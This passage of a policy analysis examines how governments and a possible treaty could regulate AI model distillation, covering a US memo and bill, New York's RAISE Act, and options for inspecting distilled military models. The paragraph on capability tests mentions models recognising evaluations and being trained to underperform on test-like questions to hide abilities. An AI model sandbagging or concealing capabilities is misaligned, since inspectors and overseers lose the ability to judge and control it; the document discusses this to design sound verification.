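The US government has tried to add public penalties to these private rules. On 23 April 2026, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. The administration promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memo imposed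 no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Congress has considered going further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would create a legal category called a "model extraction attack". As introduced, it covers unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, if the person doing it also meets one of three conditions:

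- getting around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions;
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breaking terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model.

What counts as an attack under the bill would therefore depend partly on terms set by private companies. Training that complies with the model owner's terms, or has the owner's express permission, would be exempt. The bill would not cover an American company that helped the Pentagon distil the company's own model, but it could cover a foreign ministry that distilled the model without permission.

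Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, coordination, focus and timing. This would make it easier to act when logs show that someone collected answers but not that they trained a model. It would also increase the risk of punishing someone who was only running tests.

The Secretary of State would publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on adding some of them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The bill as introduced appears to require that vote only for attacks after the government's first assessment, so the requirement might not apply to the campaigns that prompted the bill. The president could also freeze an attacker's property if it is in the United States or controlled by Americans.

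Freezing property might affect a student hosted by an American cloud company, but the bill would not give the government or the teacher's owner any rights over a student on a foreign military network. The bill aims to deter distillation by penalising the organisation that does it.

Critics mostly object to the third condition. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports the concern that terms of service are an unclear basis for federal sanctions because they differ between companies and can change often. The suggested alternative is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, similarly wants the government to punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation alone.

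That narrower rule seems fairer to ordinary developers, and officials could apply it more consistently. For an international agency, though, it would cover the wrong thing, because a military student model is just as capable when its developer used an honest account.

### Where the American measures stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill does not appear to have become law. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

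Just Security suggested that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). It is unclear whether the final text will include the distillation measures. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A separate bipartisan bill, reported in October, would have federal officials write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

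The US government does not need a new law to use the Entity List. Just Security notes that officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation threatens American security or foreign-policy interests. Commerce listed the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. An interagency panel later approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

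There is no sign that Commerce has since listed a company for distillation. In November, it added Megaspeed and six other companies in south-east Asia to the Entity List because they might divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

Measures that don't depend on terms of service may have had more effect. Since 19 November, a Commerce rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Zhipu's next flagship model is late, partly because American providers have become better at blocking distillation, according to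 a person familiar with the matter. These delays affect very large models. The computing rule would hardly affect the small student described earlier, which needs only 16 chips for a few days.

### Could contracts give an agency authority?

None of these routes gives an international agency a claim on the student. If a ministry breached OpenAI's terms, OpenAI could sue, settle or ignore it. The agency would not be a party to the contract, so it could not demand to see the student.

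State immunity adds another obstacle. Under the American Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, courts can hear some claims about a foreign state's commercial activities, and buying API access would probably count. But the Act bars the seizure of property used for military activity if the property has a military character or a defence agency controls it. OpenAI might win a judgment against a foreign defence ministry but still be unable to seize or switch off the ministry's model.

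A treaty could try to solve this by requiring every provider of a declared model to put inspection duties in its contracts. Customers would agree to disclose any model they trained on the declared model's answers, keep the training data, and admit the agency's inspectors. Contractors and resellers would have to impose the same terms on their own customers. The contract could name the agency as a beneficiary, which in many legal systems would let it enforce the duties itself.

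Arms exports offer a rough precedent. Since 2015, Germany has made some foreign buyers of small arms agree to on-site checks after delivery. The buyer's government accepts the checks as a condition of the sale and doesn't have to join a treaty. A similar condition for AI could therefore reach a ministry in a non-member state that wanted a member state's best model.

An AI agreement would be harder to enforce than the German one. A German inspector can look for particular rifles by serial number, whereas an AI inspector would be looking for a model the buyer made afterwards and might deny having made. A buyer who broke the agreement could lose access to future answers, but the student would keep working. In an American court, even a waiver of immunity would not remove the protection for military property.

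The duties would also have to be narrow, because most ordinary businesses would refuse to let foreign inspectors into their offices. A provider could limit the inspection duty to armed forces, their contractors, and customers who say they intend to train a model. Everybody else would only have to declare that they did not plan to train one.

That version would produce useful evidence, because a false declaration is easier to prove than a breach of a vague promise not to compete. A contractor might also hesitate to sign a false declaration. But it would not cover answers from published datasets, models people had already downloaded, or providers in countries outside the treaty.

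The clause would be least useful where a company and its own country's ministry were working together, because neither signatory would want to enforce it. If their state had joined the treaty, it could promise the agency access to such students directly, and the contract would add very little. If the state had not joined, nothing would oblige the company to include the clause.

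## Could a treaty bring distilled models under an international body?

States could use a treaty to give an international agency powers over their own armed forces, which private contracts can't do. But a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise inspects nuclear sites only under agreements that the state concerned has accepted. A defence ministry's student model would therefore come under an international agency only if the ministry's state had accepted the treaty, and other states would want a way to check that the state was complying.

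When a state joins a treaty, it can consent to all future inspections under it and give up the right to refuse them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example. Members can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in any member state, which has no right to refuse, though no member has ever used this power.

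### New York's distillation clause

The nearest legal precedent is a state law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, put safety duties on the developers of "frontier models". As Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, it defined a frontier model as either of these:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
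- a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of that kind, if its own compute cost was more than $5 million.

The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Because the definition includes output, it could cover a developer who had seen only the larger model's answers.

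The wording left several gaps. A ministry could say that a model for drafting supply orders did not have capabilities similar to a general chatbot's. A developer who used the teacher only to grade answers could argue that this was reinforcement learning, not supervised learning. The clause also covered only one generation of distillation. The teacher had to qualify through its own size and cost, so a model distilled from a smaller, cheaper student was not covered.

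The act's cost limit, $5 million, was also high. It counted only the final training run, at market prices for cloud computing. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to use. The smaller training run described earlier would cost a little over $3,000, so it would have to be about 1,500 times larger to reach New York's limit.

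Even then, the duties applied only to a "large developer", and a company had to have spent more than $100 million training frontier models to count as one. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, called the clause a trap for startups and gave the example of a company with $30 million in capital and $5 million spent on distillation. That company could not have met the $100 million test. The clause would mostly have affected large companies' smaller models.

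The act would not have affected a defence ministry, because it applied to "persons", which it defined as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

### Why New York dropped it

Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, relied on reports of the deal shortly after she signed and still listed the distillation clause as part of the law. But the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed and replaced the original text. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the new definition of a frontier model left out both distillation and the dollar threshold.

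Neither Hochul nor the legislature appears to have given a reason for removing this clause. In her approval message, Hochul complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That complaint could apply to the distillation clause, but she went on to discuss safety frameworks and incident reports.

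The distillation clause was most likely lost in a general rewrite. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's law, and the sponsors then bargained to add things back. California's definition had no distillation clause, so the sponsors would have had to push for one to keep it in the bill. They seem to have focused on faster incident reports and a new oversight office.

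The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law and eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. The clause may therefore technically have been in force for about a week. The amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027, and there is no sign that anyone applied the clause. Its removal is therefore little evidence of whether such a rule would work.

The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a student's total would include its base model's training but not its teacher's. The 32-billion-parameter student described earlier would come to about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements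 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use other developers' models, including through APIs, are not frontier developers.

### Covering the students of declared models

A treaty could go further than New York and cover every student of a declared model, whatever it cost to train. An origin rule like this is attractive because the agency's authority would extend to any model that acquired the teacher's abilities through distillation. Developers could not avoid it by using a small base model or a cheap training run.

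Taken literally, though, the rule would probably cover nearly every language model trained on recent web text. If training on any of a declared model's answers made a model its student, the OpenAI answers in V3-Base's web data could be enough to cover V3-Base, along with R1 and the smaller models trained on R1's answers.

In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a narrower test for a different purpose. They worry that a company could train a model on pirated books, then train a second model on the first one's outputs, leaving authors unable to prove that the second model drew on their work. Under their proposal, once a court had found the first model's training unlawful, any later model "principally derived" from it would be presumed tainted. Its developer could rebut this by proving that the later model's training had an independent, lawful source,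 or that the taint had been removed by rebuilding the model or making it unlearn the material.

They use "principally derived" to mean that the later model materially depends on the earlier one. A court would consider how much of the training data came from the earlier model and how important that data was. Strong signs of dependence include starting from the earlier model's weights, using it as a teacher, or relying on it for a large share of the synthetic training data. If only one component of a model came from the tainted source, the court could limit the taint to that component.

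A treaty could rely on the declaration of the teacher instead of the court's finding. Inspectors would first have to show some evidence of distillation, perhaps from a provider's logs or a watermark. The state would then have to open its training records or accept that the student model was covered. Mukherjee and Chang point to a similar rule in American patent law, under which a manufacturer may have to prove that it did not use a patented process, because outsiders can't see inside its factory. That reasoning applies at least as well to a military computer network, which outsiders can't see inside either.

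The consequences could also be milder than in a copyright case. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts block a tainted model or, in exceptional cases, order it destroyed. An international agency might only want to test such a model, so a mistaken presumption would do less damage.

The test is vague about quantity, however. The smaller run used four billion tokens of a teacher's answers, while its base model had read an assumed 10 trillion tokens. The answers' share of all the training data is about

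$$\frac{4 \times 10^{9}}{10 \times 10^{12}} = 0.04\%$$

The teacher's answers make up a small share of the student's total training data but all of its fine-tuning data, so the student barely depends on the teacher by the first measure and depends on it completely by the second. A court could decide that the answers were important enough to count despite their small share of the total, but this would be hard to show without retraining the model with the answers left out.

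Treating any use of a teacher as a strong sign of derivation might create the opposite problem by covering small university projects. Drafters could reduce both problems by counting only data used after pre-training and requiring the teacher's answers to exceed both a minimum number of tokens and a minimum share of that data. This would exclude most accidental contamination from the web, though a developer could still stay below the minimum share by diluting the answers with other text.

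### A duty to declare distillation

A treaty could instead require each state to declare any training run that used more than a set amount of machine-written text. The duty would fall on the student model's developer, who already knows what is in the training data. If the rule counted text from every model, inspectors would not have to work out which teacher model produced it.

The limit could be set in dollars, as in New York, or in tokens. Tokens seem better because small student models cost so little to train. A limit of one billion tokens would cover the smaller run, which used four times that many. It would not cover the Shanghai researchers' experiment, whose roughly 5,000 distilled answers would total only 25 million tokens at 5,000 tokens each. It would probably not cover Unit 96941's code summariser either, since its 2.15 million one-sentence descriptions would total 65 million tokens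 at about 30 tokens each.

A limit low enough to catch the Shanghai experiment would apply to anyone who bought about $500 worth of answers from a leading model and trained another model on them. States could burden fewer people by setting a much lower limit for armed forces and their contractors than for everyone else.

Inspectors would need ways to check what states declared. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, and several would work for distillation. Developers could keep records of their training data and show them to inspectors on request. Inspectors could scan the data with software that detects AI-written text. A treaty could also restrict how much AI-written data developers used, which models it came from, or what subjects it covered.

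A ministry might show inspectors a harmless dataset and claim it was the training data. Researchers have proposed ways to verify that particular data produced a particular model, but Scher says these need more work before inspectors could rely on them.

A treaty could borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention to deal with undeclared models. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host state's consent, could approve each warrant. The Convention lets an inspected state protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering sensitive equipment. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, since few defence ministries would let foreigners search a classified network. But a state could abuse this protection, because a model is a file and much easier to move or hide than a chemical plant.

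The main weakness is that inspectors would have to know where to look. Scher cites research suggesting that developers needed no more than about eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop about half the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. The smaller distillation run needs about as much computation, so it would be just as hard to find.

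Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agency could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for the whistleblower's family. A duty to declare distilled models would make whistleblowers' evidence much more useful, because an engineer who revealed an undeclared model would expose a clear breach of the treaty even if nobody could prove which model it was distilled from.

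### Covering models for what they can do

Under a capability rule, the agency would have authority over any model that showed certain capabilities in tests, however it was made. It would not matter whether the developer had trained it on a published dataset of another model's outputs, distilled it through an intermediate model, or failed to declare the teacher model. This rule arguably addresses the danger most directly, because a harmful model is just as harmful if it was made without distillation.

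LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a draft report for California's government that, because of distillation, some models below a compute threshold might deserve to be covered. It argued that lawmakers should include a way to update their thresholds. A treaty could do this by keeping its compute threshold for new training runs and adding a capability test for finished models.

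The tests would have to be difficult to cheat. Scher notes that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A ministry could also train its model to give poor answers to anything that looked like a test question. Inspectors might uncover hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model, but they would need its weights, and a military would be far more reluctant to hand those over than to let inspectors question the model.

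A fixed test would also cover more and more models as training improved. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, the number of years it takes to fall a hundredfold is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln k}$$

Barnett's range for *k* is 3 to 60, so the compute needed for a given ability would fall a hundredfold in about four years at the low end and just over one year at the high end. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the draft treaty's limit for any training run, could therefore take only 10²² within about four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs below that level. The agency would have to either test a growing number of small models, or raise the passing score and accept that some models it once considered dangerous were now free of oversight.

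General tests could also miss useful military models, such as Unit 96941's summariser, which would score poorly on almost any test of broad ability. That is fine if the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence. But if it is meant to oversee military AI, the agency would need tests for particular military tasks, and states would have to agree on which tasks mattered and reveal how well their models did at them.

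### Duties on the teacher's provider

The least intrusive option is to regulate only the company that sells access to the teacher model. States would require providers of declared models to carry out the monitoring and reporting discussed earlier, and would leave the student models unregulated.

This would be the easiest of the four rules to implement because leading models have few providers, their states would already have declared those models, and several providers already look for distillation. The original RAISE Act contained a small duty of this kind, requiring a large developer's safety plan to explain how the developer would test whether a frontier model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of serious harm. The amendment removed that duty too.

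Providers would also need to share information, but American companies worry that cooperating with competitors could create legal trouble. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, describes a bill that would give them a legal defence if they cooperated in good faith against a short list of AI security risks, including distillation. A treaty could extend this to providers in different countries, although governments might not want their companies to share such information with companies in rival countries.

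Provider duties would give the agency no authority over the finished student model. They would also leave open the gaps already described for published datasets and downloaded models.

### The ministry under each rule

The table shows how each rule would apply to a ministry whose state had joined the treaty.

| Rule | If the ministry used a foreign teacher | If the ministry used a domestic teacher |
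|---|---|---|
| Origin | The provider's logs could give inspectors enough evidence to shift the burden of proof | The provider would have little reason to supply evidence |
| Declaration | A report from the provider could justify a challenge inspection | Inspectors would depend on whistleblowers or intelligence |
| Capability | The agency could test the student if it found it | The same |
| Provider duties | The provider could close the account and report the ministry | The state would have to report its own ministry |

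If the ministry's state had not joined the treaty, only the provider duties would have any direct effect. A treaty can't oblige a non-member to admit inspectors, but it can oblige member states to stop their companies from supplying it. Losing access could matter a great deal to a ministry that needed more answers.

In the domestic case, all four rules depend on an insider disclosing the violation or on another state's spies. But a rule could still help by making the state's obligations clear. Without one, a government could openly tell its favoured AI company to build military student models without breaking any promise. With a duty to declare them, it would have to do so secretly, and everyone involved would know they were breaking a treaty. Some officials and engineers would refuse to take part, and others might disclose the work.

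The rules would also work better together. Inspectors could use providers' reports to decide where to look, and a declaration duty would give them a right to ask questions. They could then use a capability test to decide whether the student needed further oversight. They would not have to prove exactly how much the student had learned from a particular teacher, which is the hardest part of an origin rule.

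### What the United States and China might accept

Any of these rules would probably need support from both Washington and Beijing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council and relies on their influence to bring in other countries. Both governments have taken positions on distillation, but their arguments are mainly about companies and intellectual property.

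The American government objects to distillation when a foreign company does it without permission. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the White House memo of April 2026 accepted that the technique also has legitimate uses, including in making open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar distinction on 22 July, when he threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese firms for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", as quoted in Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026).

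The American complaint is partly military. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) lists an adversary's military and intelligence use of distilled abilities as one of three main concerns. But the United States has so far responded with warnings and threats of its own sanctions, and has not proposed letting an international body inspect any distilled models, including the Pentagon's.

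China's government describes distillation as a neutral technique in common use and calls the American position a double standard. On 27 July, its Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of politicising technology and imposing sanctions on "groundless pretexts", in Sinocism's translation (2026). After the American agencies published their advisory in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and called for more cooperation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*.

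The charge of a double standard is partly fair, since American companies use distillation too. Washington can reply that a company may do what it likes with its own model, and that using thousands of fake accounts to distill someone else's is different. That is a good answer in a dispute about property but a much weaker one in a dispute about safety, because a student model trained with permission may be just as dangerous.

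At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials were reportedly open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no commitments. A deal between the two governments on that basis might reduce large-scale distillation by companies such as DeepSeek, but it would not cover a ministry using a domestic model with the owner's permission.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since moved a little closer on AI in general. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not try to define it.

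Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the most relevant part of the summit's outcome for armed forces, but it covers how they use AI, not where their models come from. A ministry could comply by having an officer approve its student model's recommendations, without disclosing that the model exists.

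The summit does not appear to have produced any agreement on distillation or inspections. On the same day, Trump said he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved.

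In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries begin with a modest exchange of technical best practices instead of an arms-control treaty. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. Distillation through an API is largely a question of access to American models, so their approach would probably leave it out. That may be sensible if the aim is to keep the talks going, but it would postpone any agreement on distilled models.

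China would probably find an origin rule the hardest of the four to accept, because it would seem to confirm the American view that students of American models are suspect and would fall heavily on Chinese developers. A declaration duty that applied equally to every teacher would answer the charge of a double standard. But it would require the United States to declare students that its own companies had made for the Pentagon, which Washington has shown no interest in doing.

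Provider duties would be easier for both governments because neither would have to open its military networks. The United States already wants its companies to detect distillation, and China might welcome help in protecting its own models. The two governments could use the new safety channel to warn each other about large campaigns without agreeing on what counts as theft. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let members change its thresholds after it came into force, so states could start with provider duties and negotiate a rule on military student models later.
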